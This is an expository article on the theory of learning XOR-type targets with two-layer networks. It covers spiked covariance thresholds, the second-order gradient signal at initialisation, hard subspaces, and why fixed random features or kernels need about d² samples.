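# Why XOR-type targets are hard for shallow networks trained by gradient descent, and what spike-based analyses explain

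## What is the XOR problem in high dimensions, and what is a spike?

Exclusive or (XOR) is the logical operation that returns true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In machine learning, the XOR problem means learning a label that depends on whether two features of the data agree or differ. It is a standard test case in neural network theory because a network with one hidden layer can solve it but a linear classifier cannot. In high-dimensional versions, each data point has hundreds or thousands of features, but only two of them (or two combinations of them) matter, and the learner must identify them from the data. Some of the recent theory uses random matrices. Most eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill one continuous band. An eigenvalue outside the band is called a spike, and it often reflects structure in the data.

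### From the truth table to a network of four units

Write true and false as +1 and −1, and let the label y be +1 when the two inputs differ:

| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

In this notation, y = −x₁x₂. Neither input alone carries any information about the label, because fixing either one leaves two rows, one with y = +1 and the other with y = −1.

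A linear classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To get the two middle rows right, it needs w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The first and last rows need w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0. Since b can't be both positive and negative, no straight line separates the classes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made examples of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, on the limits of an early learning machine with a single layer of adjustable weights. They knew that a network with another layer can separate the classes.

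A two-layer network supplies that layer. Each of its N hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and passes it through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, a pair of units with opposite weights produces an absolute value, and two such pairs solve XOR:

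f(x) = ½ [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)] = (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) / 2

At (+1, −1) this is (2 − 0)/2 = 1, and at (+1, +1) it is (0 − 2)/2 = −1. It equals −x₁x₂ on all four rows. For other real inputs its size can differ from that of the product, but its sign is still right, because |x₁ − x₂| exceeds |x₁ + x₂| precisely when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the same four units in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, so that the four points lie on the axes and each unit depends on a single coordinate.

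Four is also the minimum for a network whose hidden units have no constant offset. A positive output at (+1, −1) requires a unit with positive output weight that is active there. That unit outputs zero at the opposite point (−1, +1), which has the same label, so a second unit must be active there. The other class needs two more units, with negative output weights. With offsets, two units can reproduce the table. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) give the same minimum width of four for a noisy version of the problem in *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*.

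Four weight vectors are therefore enough to represent the answer for any input dimension d, but finding them is hard. They have d entries each and should all lie in one particular plane. On average, a random direction has only 2/d of its squared length in that plane, which is 0.2% when d = 1,000. Training has to increase this component until it dominates.

### Training with fresh samples and with reused ones

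Gradient descent is the usual way to search for the weights. It starts from random values and measures the network's errors with a loss function, such as the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). This loss is close to zero when f(x) is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label y. Gradient descent then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from one sample or a small batch at a time.

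Theoretical results differ in where those samples come from. In fresh-sample training, also known as online or single-pass SGD, every step uses data the network has never seen, so the total number of samples is the number of steps times the batch size. Because the new samples are independent of the current weights, each step follows the gradient of the true expected loss on average, and the network has no chance to memorise particular points. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, call fresh sampling a crucial assumption of their analysis. They draw one new sample per step, as do Ben Arous and colleagues.

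The alternative, which is closer to ordinary practice, is to fix a set of n samples and minimise the average loss over that set, reusing the same samples at every step. Wei and colleagues analyse a loss of this form, with an added penalty on large weights. A theorem proved for fresh samples may not hold for reused ones, because the weights depend on the samples after the first step. Later gradients are then no longer unbiased estimates of the true gradient, and the training error can fall to zero while the error on new points stays high.

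### Isotropic inputs and Gaussian clusters

Papers use two main ways to embed the four-row XOR table in d dimensions, and the difference between them matters for almost every later result.

*Isotropic XOR* uses inputs whose covariance matrix is the identity, so every direction has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. In the random-sign version, all d coordinates are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is y = −x₁x₂. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) uses this version. In the Gaussian version, the coordinates are independent standard normal variables and the label is the sign of −x₁x₂. The relevant features are in the first two coordinates only for convenience. Rotating the data does not affect Glasgow's training procedure, so the result also holds when the two features are unknown combinations of the measured coordinates.

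The *XOR mixture* consists of four Gaussian clusters centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are orthogonal and equally long. The clusters at ±μ form one class and those at ±ν the other, and every cluster has the same variance in all d directions. If μ points along x₁ − x₂ and ν along x₁ + x₂, the centres are the four rows of the table up to scale. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues study this mixture in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026), as do Ben Arous and colleagues and Refinetti and colleagues.

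How hard the mixture is depends on how far the clusters stand apart relative to the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) here means the squared distance of a centre from the origin, divided by the noise variance along one direction. The papers scale their data differently, but all of them fit on this scale:

| Source | Squared length of a centre | Noise variance per direction | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
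| Cranston and colleagues | r²/d | 1/d | r² |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | 1 | 1/λ | λ |
| Refinetti and colleagues | 1 | σ² | 1/σ² |
| Glasgow (random signs) | 2 | 1, but 0 in the plane of the centres | 2 |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 1, but 0 in the plane of the centres | 1 |

The r² of Cranston and colleagues and the λ of Ben Arous and colleagues are the same quantity. Refinetti and colleagues' "snr" is its square root, r, so a value of 3 on their axis corresponds to λ = 9.

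No classifier is perfect on the mixture, because the noise also acts within the plane of the centres and moves some points nearer to a centre of the wrong class. Refinetti and colleagues give the error of an oracle that knows the four centres and assigns each point to the nearest as ½(1 − erf(r/2)²), where erf is the error function. This error is about 27% at r² = 2, 2.5% at r² = 10 (the value in Ben Arous and colleagues' simulations), and 0.002% at r² = 36 (the value in one of Cranston and colleagues' simulations). Random-sign data also have r² = 2, but a perfect classifier exists for them because the noise is confined to the d − 2 coordinates outside the plane of the centres. Their four centres are ±(e₁ − e₂) and ±(e₁ + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the unit vectors along the first two coordinates. The r² scale is therefore better for comparing mixtures with one another than for comparing a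 mixture with random-sign data.

### What the inputs reveal without their labels

If lengths are scaled so that the noise has variance 1, the mixture has variance 1 + r²/2 along μ. The extra r²/2 comes from the centres, which lie at +r or −r on that axis for half of the points and at 0 for the other half. The variance is the same along ν, and it is 1 in every other direction. Given enough unlabelled inputs, one could therefore find the plane of the centres from the two directions of largest variance. Because the variances along μ and ν are equal, the covariance identifies only the plane, not the two axes within it.

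For random signs, the centres have squared length 2 and contribute a variance of 1 to each direction in the plane. The plane has no noise, so this is its total variance in each direction. It equals the variance in every direction outside the plane, so the covariance is the identity. In the hybrid distribution of Wei and colleagues, the centres contribute only ½, so the plane has less variance than the other directions and the covariance has two unusually small eigenvalues.

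With isotropic inputs, no amount of unlabelled data helps find the relevant plane. A standard Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. Random signs do have preferred axes, but swapping any two coordinates leaves their distribution unchanged, so nothing distinguishes the two relevant coordinates from the rest. Finding the plane therefore requires labels, and the lowest-order statistic that identifies it is the label-weighted covariance, the average of y times xxᵀ.

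The two models should be kept apart because a method may succeed on the mixture partly because of variance that it could have found without labels, and such a result does not carry over to isotropic data. Glasgow similarly notes that some earlier work achieves better sample complexities than have so far been achieved on the isotropic problem, but for XOR data that are not isotropic and whose cluster separation grows without limit.

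### Bulk, spike and threshold in the mixture's covariance

Whether there are enough samples depends on a sharp condition, which is easiest to see in the mixture's own covariance matrix. The sample covariance of n samples in d dimensions is the average of xxᵀ over the data. If the data contain only noise, every eigenvalue of the true covariance equals 1. With a fixed d and an enormous n, the sample eigenvalues would all be close to 1 too. But with n = 4d, say 4,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, they spread over the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², which is 0.25 to 2.25, with a density known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. This band is called the *bulk*, and its width is due entirely to estimation error.

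Now put the clusters back. The true covariance keeps d − 2 eigenvalues at 1 and gains two at 1 + θ, with excess variance θ = r²/2. Statisticians know this arrangement, in which all but a few eigenvalues are equal, as the spiked covariance model of Iain Johnstone. Two extra eigenvalues among a thousand do not alter the bulk. Whether they show up outside it depends on θ. Writing c for d/n:

- If θ > √c, the two largest sample eigenvalues settle at (1 + θ)(1 + c/θ), outside the bulk. They are *spikes*, or outliers.
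- If θ ≤ √c, they settle at the bulk's upper edge, (1 + √c)², and look like noise.

Sample eigenvectors begin to align with the true direction at the same threshold. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) derives the limit of the squared alignment, the share of a sample eigenvector's squared length that lies in the true direction. Above the threshold the limit is (1 − c/θ²)/(1 + c/θ), and for a single spike below the threshold it is zero. When two spikes are equally strong, as they are here, the formula gives the share that lies in the plane spanned by the two true directions.

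With n = 4d, √c is ½, so the threshold θ = ½ corresponds to r² = 1:

| SNR r² | True variance in the plane | Limit of the two largest sample eigenvalues | Squared alignment with the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 (bulk edge) | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 (bulk edge) | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.3 | 0.94 |

At r² = 0.5, the variance in the plane is 25% higher than in directions orthogonal to it, but in the limit the leading eigenvectors of the sample covariance have none of their squared length in the plane. At r² = 2, each has 60% of its squared length there, compared with 0.2% for a random direction. Noise also inflates the sample eigenvalue to 2.5, when the true variance is 2.

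Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also show where the threshold comes from. Suppose there is one spike of excess variance θ in a direction unrelated to the noise. Then a number z outside the bulk is an eigenvalue only if T(z) = 1/θ, where T(z) is the average of t/(z − t) over the eigenvalues t of the pure-noise matrix. T(z) is largest at the bulk's upper edge and falls towards zero as z increases. It is finite even at the edge, because too few eigenvalues lie close to the edge to make the average blow up. For n = 4d, the edge is at z = 2.25, where T(z) = 2. If θ = 1, the equation becomes T(z) = 1, which holds at z = 2.5. If θ = 0.4, T(z) would have to be 2.5, which is above its maximum, so no eigenvalue leaves the bulk.

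This change of behaviour is called the *BBP transition* after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it for Gaussian data with complex entries in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. They conjectured the same critical value for real data, but remarked that they had no intuitive reason for that value yet. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, by Baik and Silverstein, then established the general rule for where the sample eigenvalues settle, as Sakuma and Valeau (2026) recount in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*. The XOR mixture obeys the same threshold, although it is not a single Gaussian cloud. Cranston and colleagues prove that a matrix built from the distances between points of the mixture has two isolated eigenvalues exactly when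 r² > 2/√(n/d), and this threshold is again 1 at n = 4d.

These results are limits for large matrices, and the eigenvalues fluctuate in a finite sample. For a single Gaussian spike of strength θ = 1 at n = 4d, a central limit theorem of Bai and Yao, restated by Sakuma and Valeau, gives the spike eigenvalue a standard deviation of √(6/n). With 4,000 samples that is about 0.04, much smaller than the gap of 0.25 between the spike and the bulk. The gap shrinks as θ approaches the threshold, so a spike that exists in theory can be hard to distinguish from the edge of the bulk in a finite sample.

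Solving the threshold for n shows that the plane appears when n > 4d/r⁴, which means more than d samples at r² = 2 and more than 16d at r² = 0.5. Because the required number of samples is proportional to d, much of the theory works in the *proportional regime*, where n and d both tend to infinity with a fixed ratio. In this regime, estimation error never averages out and thresholds persist. If n grows faster than d, the bulk shrinks to a point and, as Sakuma and Valeau note, every spike of fixed strength becomes visible. Analyses of networks must also specify the width N. Cranston and colleagues let it grow in proportion to n and d, while Ben Arous and colleagues hold it fixed.

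The same vocabulary applies to matrices that describe a network rather than its inputs, such as the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, or the conjugate kernel, the n by n matrix of inner products between the hidden-layer outputs of the data points. For each matrix, one can ask whether a spike exists and what its eigenvector aligns with. A spike can exist without its eigenvector aligning with the labels, as happens in the n by n matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ between the data points themselves. This matrix has, up to scale, the same nonzero eigenvalues as the sample covariance, so above the threshold it has the same two spikes. Its eigenvectors have one entry per data point. In the noiseless picture, a spike's eigenvector along μ is positive on the cluster at μ, negative on the cluster at −μ, and zero on the other two. It therefore helps locate the clusters, but it is uncorrelated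 with the XOR label, because μ and −μ have the same label and their contributions cancel in the eigenvector's inner product with the vector of labels.

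## Why must the two directions be learned together?

The cancellation between μ and −μ affects every label-weighted average that is linear in the input. It also occurs with isotropic inputs, where it removes every first-order clue to the relevant features. The remaining clues are second-order, meaning they involve products of two coordinates. They exist from the start of training, but a randomly initialised hidden unit responds to them only weakly.

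### First and second moments

The simplest test for a relevant feature is its average product with the label. When the inputs are random signs and the label is y = −x₁x₂, this average for x₁ is E[yx₁] = −E[x₁²x₂] = −E[x₂] = 0, where E is the average over the data distribution. The same holds for x₂. Every other coordinate is independent of the label and has mean zero, so the whole vector E[yx] is zero and no linear function of the input correlates with the label.

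Nonlinear functions of x₁ do not help either, because x₁ and y are independent, as in the truth table. Without x₁, the other d − 1 features together carry no information about y. Given x₂, however, x₁ determines the label, which equals x₁ where x₂ = −1 and −x₁ where x₂ = +1. So x₁ and y are perfectly correlated in each half of the data, but with opposite signs, and the correlation averages to zero overall.

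The label-weighted covariance M = E[y xxᵀ] tests pairs of coordinates. Its entry for coordinates i and j is −E[x₁x₂xᵢxⱼ], which is −1 if i and j are 1 and 2 in either order, and zero otherwise. Hence M = −(e₁e₂ᵀ + e₂e₁ᵀ), and

- M(e₁ − e₂) = +1 · (e₁ − e₂),
- M(e₁ + e₂) = −1 · (e₁ + e₂),

while the other d − 2 eigenvalues are zero. To see what the signs mean, note that wᵀMw = E[y(w·x)²] for any vector w. If w is the unit vector along e₁ − e₂, then (w·x)² is 2 on every point with y = +1 and 0 on every point with y = −1. The positive class is spread out along e₁ − e₂, and the negative class along e₁ + e₂.

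The same matrix works for the other versions of the problem. On the XOR mixture with unit noise, M = (μμᵀ − ννᵀ)/2, because the noise is equal in both classes and cancels. Its nonzero eigenvalues are ±r²/2, so it separates the two axes that the unlabelled covariance leaves mixed. Cranston and colleagues likewise describe the mixture as having zero class means but quadratically separable classes. With Gaussian inputs and y = −sign(x₁x₂), the off-diagonal entry becomes −E|x₁| · E|x₂| = −2/π, and the eigenvalues are about ±0.64. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) obtains the same factor as a special case of a formula for the sign of a product of several Gaussian variables. These results are all exact averages. In a finite sample, noise spreads the d − 2 zero eigenvalues into a bulk, as it does for the ordinary covariance.

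### The gradient of one hidden unit

Gradient descent never forms M explicitly, but M appears in the gradient. Consider a hidden unit with weights w and output weight a, in a network whose output is still close to zero on every input. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is then close to −y times a constant. Glasgow doubles the logistic loss, which makes the constant 1. Because this slope hardly depends on the other units, each unit evolves almost independently at this stage. Gradient descent moves w in the direction

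a E[y σ′(w·x) x],

where σ is the activation function and σ′ its slope. If σ is smooth and w is small, σ′(w·x) is approximately σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w·x), and the direction becomes

a σ′(0) E[yx] + a σ″(0) M w.

The first term is zero for XOR. The leading term that remains is the label-weighted covariance multiplied by the unit's own weights.

The ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but averaging over the irrelevant coordinates leads to the same form. Glasgow pairs each data point with another that has the same irrelevant coordinates and the opposite values of x₁ and x₂. Both points have the same label. If the unit is active on both, their contributions within the relevant plane cancel, and if it is inactive on both, there is nothing to cancel. Only the pairs in which x₁ and x₂ decide whether the unit is active contribute. For a random w in 1,000 dimensions, these are about 3% of the pairs.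 The resulting direction within the plane is approximately

a M w / (√(2π) ‖w‖).

The factor 1/(√(2π) ‖w‖) takes the place of σ″(0). It is the approximate probability density of w·x at the kink.

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) derives the same leading term for polynomial targets on Gaussian inputs. Its version of M is the average matrix of the target's second derivatives, which is the same matrix for the product −x₁x₂. The paper expands the gradient with respect to a unit-length weight vector in powers of 1/√d. The term with M is of order 1/√d, and all later terms are of order 1/d or smaller. The main theorem requires M to be nonzero in every relevant direction. The product meets this condition because the eigenvectors for M's two nonzero eigenvalues span the whole plane.

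The leading term is small because M discards everything outside the plane. A random unit vector w has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction, or 0.03 when d = 1,000, so Mw has a length of about √(2/d), or 0.045. The gradient points the right way from the first step, but it weakens as the dimension grows.

### Why the start is close to a saddle

Let p be the component of w along e₁ − e₂ and q its component along e₁ + e₂, both measured with unit vectors. As long as the network's output is near zero and p and q are small, the part of the expected loss that depends on w is approximately

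−a (p² − q²) / (2√(2π) ‖w‖).

If p = q = 0, the unit's output does not depend on the relevant coordinates, so the average gradient is exactly zero, however long w is. For a positive output weight a, such a point is a saddle point, because the loss falls as p moves away from zero in either direction and rises as q moves away from zero.

Random initialisation gives p and q a size of about ‖w‖/√d, so each unit starts close to the saddle but not on it. A unit with a > 0 moves towards e₁ − e₂ or its opposite, whichever is nearer, and a unit with a < 0 moves towards e₁ + e₂ or its opposite. The push is proportional to the component already present, so that component grows exponentially and the unit leaves the saddle after a time of order log d.

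### The information exponent and targets with a linear part

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) quantifies this kind of flatness for problems with a single hidden direction, where the expected loss depends only on m, the cosine of the angle between the current estimate and that direction. The *information exponent* k is the order of the first nonzero derivative of the loss at m = 0. Near that point, the gradient is proportional to m to the power k − 1. Since m is about 1/√d at a random start, the initial gradient has constant size for k = 1, size 1/√d for k = 2, and size 1/d for k = 3.

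For Gaussian inputs, the target determines the exponent, which is the lowest degree of any mean-zero polynomial that correlates with the target. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) states this definition using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the Gaussian distribution. XOR has exponent 2 because E[yx] is zero and M is not.

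The exponent k controls how long online SGD takes to achieve *weak recovery*, a correlation with the hidden direction that stays above zero as the dimension d grows. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the number of samples required grows like d for k = 1, like d log d for k = 2, and like d to the power k − 1 for larger k. Their upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. For k of 2 or more, weak recovery takes almost all the samples, since the rest of training needs only a number proportional to d. The theorem does not cover XOR, which has two hidden directions, but it explains why a second-order signal need not make learning much slower. An exponent of 2 requires only slightly more samples than an exponent of 1, whereas an exponent of 3 requires about d².

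Adding a linear part removes the saddle. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ on Gaussian inputs has E[yx₁] = 1, so its exponent is 1 and every unit receives a push of constant size along e₁. Given x₁, the target is also linear in x₂. Troiani and colleagues show that the best gradient-type method learns both directions in one step, however small the ratio n/d, because it may transform the labels first. The squared label, x₁²(1 + x₂)², has an average product of 2 with x₂, while the original label's average product with x₂ is 0. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi instead subtract the best linear fit from the labels before training, so that it does not dominate the first step and obscure the term with M.

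A coordinate that correlates with the label can also interfere with learning XOR. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) keep the label y = −x₁x₂ on random signs but make a third coordinate, x₃, agree with y with probability 1 − λ. The covariance of the inputs is still the identity, but E[yx₃] is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 for λ = 0.1. Early in training, the weights on x₃ and the weights in the XOR plane both grow exponentially at rates of the same order, but the weights on x₃ also get a constant push, which is larger than the corresponding term for the XOR directions by a factor of about √d, up to logarithms.

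LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this head start decides the outcome if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d. After about as many steps as are enough to learn plain XOR, the network is right on almost all points where x₃ agrees with the label and wrong on almost all the others. Less is known about a fixed λ, where a proof exists only for a simplified model of a single unit. In their simulations with d = 100 and ten hidden units, some units later learn the XOR directions if λ is large enough, while others keep the x₃ direction.

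### Which two directions?

XOR's two directions must be learned together if they are the coordinates x₁ and x₂, but this is not true of every pair of directions. Neither coordinate alone carries any information about the label; once the learner has one, the other becomes a first-order clue.

It is less true of the axes e₁ − e₂ and e₁ + e₂. For the Gaussian product z₁z₂, define u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Then

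z₁z₂ = (u² − v²)/2,

which is a sum of one function of u and one function of v. Each axis is detectable by itself, since u² has an average product of 1 with the target and v² an average product of −1. A learner can thus find u without having found v. On the other hand, finding v provides no first-order clue to u. Changing the sign of u leaves both v and the target as they were, so the average of u is zero whatever their values.

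Damian, Lee and Bruna make this precise by asking what remains to be learned once some of the directions are known. Their measure is the lowest degree at which the remaining directions show up in an average that may depend on the label and on the known directions. For Gaussian XOR it takes these values:

| Known directions | Remaining directions | Lowest degree |
|---|---|---|
| none | z₁ and z₂ | 2 |
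| z₂ | z₁ | 1 |
| v | u | 2 |

When neither direction is known yet, the second-order statistics reveal both u and v at once, so the decomposition has a single stage. Transforming the labels cannot lower the degree either, because XOR labels take only two values, and any function of a two-valued label only shifts and rescales it.

For random signs, the learner does not even need both axes. Since x₁² = x₂² = 1,

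−x₁x₂ = 1 − (x₁ + x₂)²/2 = 1 − |x₁ + x₂|,

where the last step uses the fact that x₁ + x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2. Two ReLU units with weights e₁ + e₂ and −(e₁ + e₂), plus a constant added to the output, compute the label exactly. The constant is essential. Without it, and without offsets in the hidden units, any network built on x₁ + x₂ alone outputs zero when x₁ + x₂ = 0, which is where the label is +1. Glasgow's network has neither, so it does need both axes.

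How much a second axis adds depends on the input distribution. The table compares the error of the best possible rule that uses only one of the two axes with the error of the best rule that uses both:

| Data | One axis | Both axes |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0% | 0% |
| XOR mixture, r² = 10 | about 8% | 2.5% |
| Gaussian inputs, y = −sign(x₁x₂) | 25% | 0% |

In the Gaussian case, the label is +1 when |v| exceeds |u|. Someone who sees only u can guess +1 when |u| is small and −1 otherwise, and will be right three times out of four.

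A learner has to find both coordinates together, within a single weight vector. The output of a unit with w = e₁ is independent of the label, but because Me₁ = −e₂, its gradient points toward the missing coordinate, with a strength that does not shrink with the dimension. If training could find x₁ first, x₂ would follow quickly. But there is no first-order signal for finding x₁, so the weights on both coordinates have to grow from about 1/√d at the same time, with equal signs in some units and opposite signs in others.

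### Hard subspaces

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, give a general definition that captures this situation for Gaussian inputs. Let z be the vector of relevant coordinates, and let U be a subspace of the space in which z lives. Write z_U for the part of z inside U and z_⊥ for the part orthogonal to it. The subspace U is hard if

E[z_U | y, z_⊥] = 0.

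A subspace U is hard if the average position inside U is zero even when the label and all the relevant coordinates outside U are known. Combining hard subspaces gives another hard subspace, so there is a unique largest one, which Montanari and Wang call *the* hard subspace. Its orthogonal complement is the easy subspace.

For Gaussian XOR, let U be the whole plane. No relevant direction lies outside it, so the condition reduces to E[z | y] = 0. This holds because z and −z have the same label. The whole plane is therefore hard, and the easy subspace contains only the zero vector.

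Inside the plane, the lines along u and v are both hard, by the sign-change argument above. The line along z₁ is not hard, because y and z₂ together determine the sign of z₁, and the average of z₁ given both is ±√(2/π), or about ±0.8. The plane is still hard because the condition for the z₁ line applies only when z₂ is already known, and no first-order statistic reveals z₂.

Montanari and Wang give an example in which only one of the two directions is hard to learn. Their target is a generic function of z₁ and z₂ that stays the same when the two arguments are swapped. This symmetry makes the direction z₁ − z₂ hard but leaves z₁ + z₂ easy. XOR also stays the same when both arguments change sign, and this second symmetry makes z₁ + z₂ hard too.

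Montanari and Wang prove that, in the proportional regime, the correlation between the weights and the hard subspace after any fixed number of gradient steps on the full data set tends to zero as n and d grow. This is consistent with the saddle, where a fixed number of steps can multiply an overlap of 1/√d only by a bounded factor. Their assumptions include a smooth activation function and a label that varies continuously with z, so the theorem as stated applies to the product −z₁z₂ but not to its sign or to ReLU networks.

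"Hard" here does not mean computationally intractable, as Montanari and Wang themselves stress. Troiani and colleagues use a different vocabulary, in which the same XOR directions count as "easy":

| Statistics of z given the label | Troiani and colleagues | Montanari and Wang | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of z depends on y | trivial | easy | z₁ + z₁z₂ |
| Average is zero, but second moments depend on y | easy | hard | z₁z₂ and its sign |
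| Neither depends on y | hard | hard | sign of z₁z₂z₃ |

The middle row has a sharp sample threshold. Troiani and colleagues analyse approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that is provably the best gradient-type method for a fixed number of iterations. When the labels are the sign of z₁z₂ and the algorithm starts with a small hint about the hidden directions, it makes progress only if n/d exceeds π²/4, or about 2.47. If the labels are the products themselves, which carry more information than their signs, the threshold is only about 0.59. The proof requires a hint whose strength does not shrink with d. Their simulations at d = 500 support the conjecture that the algorithm also succeeds from a purely random start above the same threshold. For the sign, the threshold comes directly from the label-weighted covariance, as one divided by the square of its eigenvalue, 2/π.

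## Why does a fixed hidden layer miss XOR when samples only match the dimension?

Gradient descent can amplify the weak second-order signal only by moving the hidden weights. If these weights stay fixed, training can still adjust how the network combines its hidden units, and with enough random units some combination computes the XOR label. But when the clusters stay a fixed distance apart, finding that combination takes about d² samples.

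### Training only the readout

A *random-features* model fixes the hidden weights w₁, …, w_N at random values and trains only the output weights a₁, …, a_N in f(x) = Σ aₖ σ(wₖ·x). Training is then linear regression or classification on the N nonlinear features σ(wₖ·x). Ridge regression and many similar methods use these features only through their inner products. For the training points, these inner products, scaled by 1/N, are the entries of the conjugate kernel, Kᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ σ(wₖ·xᵢ) σ(wₖ·xⱼ).

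The *neural tangent kernel* describes networks whose hidden weights move, but only slightly. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, derive it by expanding the network to first order around its initial weights. If training changes the weights by δaₖ and δwₖ, the output changes by approximately

Σ δaₖ σ(wₖ·x) + Σ aₖ σ′(wₖ·x) (δwₖ·x).

This expression is linear in the trained parameters. It adds Nd features of the form σ′(wₖ·x)xⱼ to the N random features, and all of them stay fixed. Very wide networks with a suitable initialisation remain close to this approximation throughout training.

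As the width grows, both models become kernel methods, whose predictor is Σ βᵢ K(xᵢ, x), with one coefficient per training point. If the initial weights are Gaussian, K(x, x′) depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them. Rotating the data therefore leaves the kernel unchanged, and no direction in input space has an advantage.

### One quadratic feature among half a million

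Ghorbani and colleagues show how this symmetry limits learning when the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and therefore isotropic. They prove that if n is below d^(2−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the squared error of such a kernel method on new points is asymptotically at least that of the best linear function of x. For an XOR target, the best linear function is zero everywhere, so the kernel method does no better than ignoring the input. The bound holds even if someone who knows the target picks the coefficients βᵢ. It also covers the tangent kernels of deep fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights, so extra layers do not help in this regime.

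The exponent 2 comes from the number of quadratic features. In d variables there are d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products of two different coordinates, or d(d + 1)/2 quadratic features. For d = 1,000 this is 500,500. The target x₁x₂ is one of them, and the kernel's symmetry gives it no more weight than the others. A predictor fitted to n samples lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the functions K(xᵢ, ·), and the orientation of this space is random relative to the target. On average, the space can account for at most about 2n/d² of the target's variance. With 4,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.8%.

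A similar count applies to the width when data are unlimited. Ghorbani and colleagues show that random features need about d² hidden units to fit a quadratic target, whereas tangent features need only somewhat more than d units, because each unit supplies d features. In their simulations with a quadratic target and d between 20 and 100, random features did not beat a constant prediction, while the tangent model's error fell as the sample grew. The tangent model reduces only the width needed, and when data are limited both models still need about d² samples.

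Wei and colleagues prove a matching result for classification error on their hybrid distribution, which has four noiseless centres in the plane and random signs in the other coordinates. With at most d² samples, every predictor in the span of the tangent kernel misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new points, except with probability at most d⁻⁵ over the sample. A network with at least four hidden units that minimises the logistic loss plus a weak penalty on large weights has an error of order at most √(d/n) when trained on n samples, so a sufficiently large multiple of d samples makes its error small. This second result is about the global minimum of the network's penalised loss, and does not establish that gradient descent on a narrow network reaches that minimum.

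The proof also shows how the kernel fails. A kernel function that concentrates on the two informative coordinates has a very large norm, and a limited sample cannot produce such a function. Any function in the span of the samples must instead rely heavily on the noise coordinates, which together can fit the training labels, but the fit does not generalize to new points.

### Kernels and trained networks on the mixture

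On the XOR mixture, stronger separation between the clusters can make up for a lack of samples. Refinetti and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing random features with a ReLU network of only four hidden units, both trained by single-pass SGD on the squared error. They derived equations that track the network's overlaps with the four centres and checked them against simulations in 1,000 dimensions. They computed the final error of random features from a formula, mostly for d = 10,000 and twice as many features as dimensions.

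The four-unit network came close to the error of the oracle that knows the centres, at every SNR they tried. The random features came close only at high SNR. When the researchers varied the noise, the dimension and the number of features, all the error curves collapsed onto one, with the change from failure to success at around

r² ≈ d/√N.

For d = 10,000 and N = 20,000, this gives r² ≈ 71. Clusters that far apart hardly overlap, so the oracle misclassifies only about three points in a billion. At any fixed r², however, the error of random features tends to 50% as d and N grow in proportion.

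A short calculation gives the same scaling. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and a hidden unit has a random weight vector w of length 1. Moving from the origin to the centre μ shifts the unit's input by w·μ, which is about r/√d. To first order, the unit's average output rises at μ by as much as it falls at −μ, so the class average does not change. The classes differ only through the second-order effect, which has size r²/d. Over N units, these small differences form a vector of length about r²√N/d, while the noise along that vector is of order 1. The two are equal when r² ≈ d/√N. Refinetti and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. At low SNR, the feature map moves the four centres linearly, so they keep their XOR arrangement in feature space.

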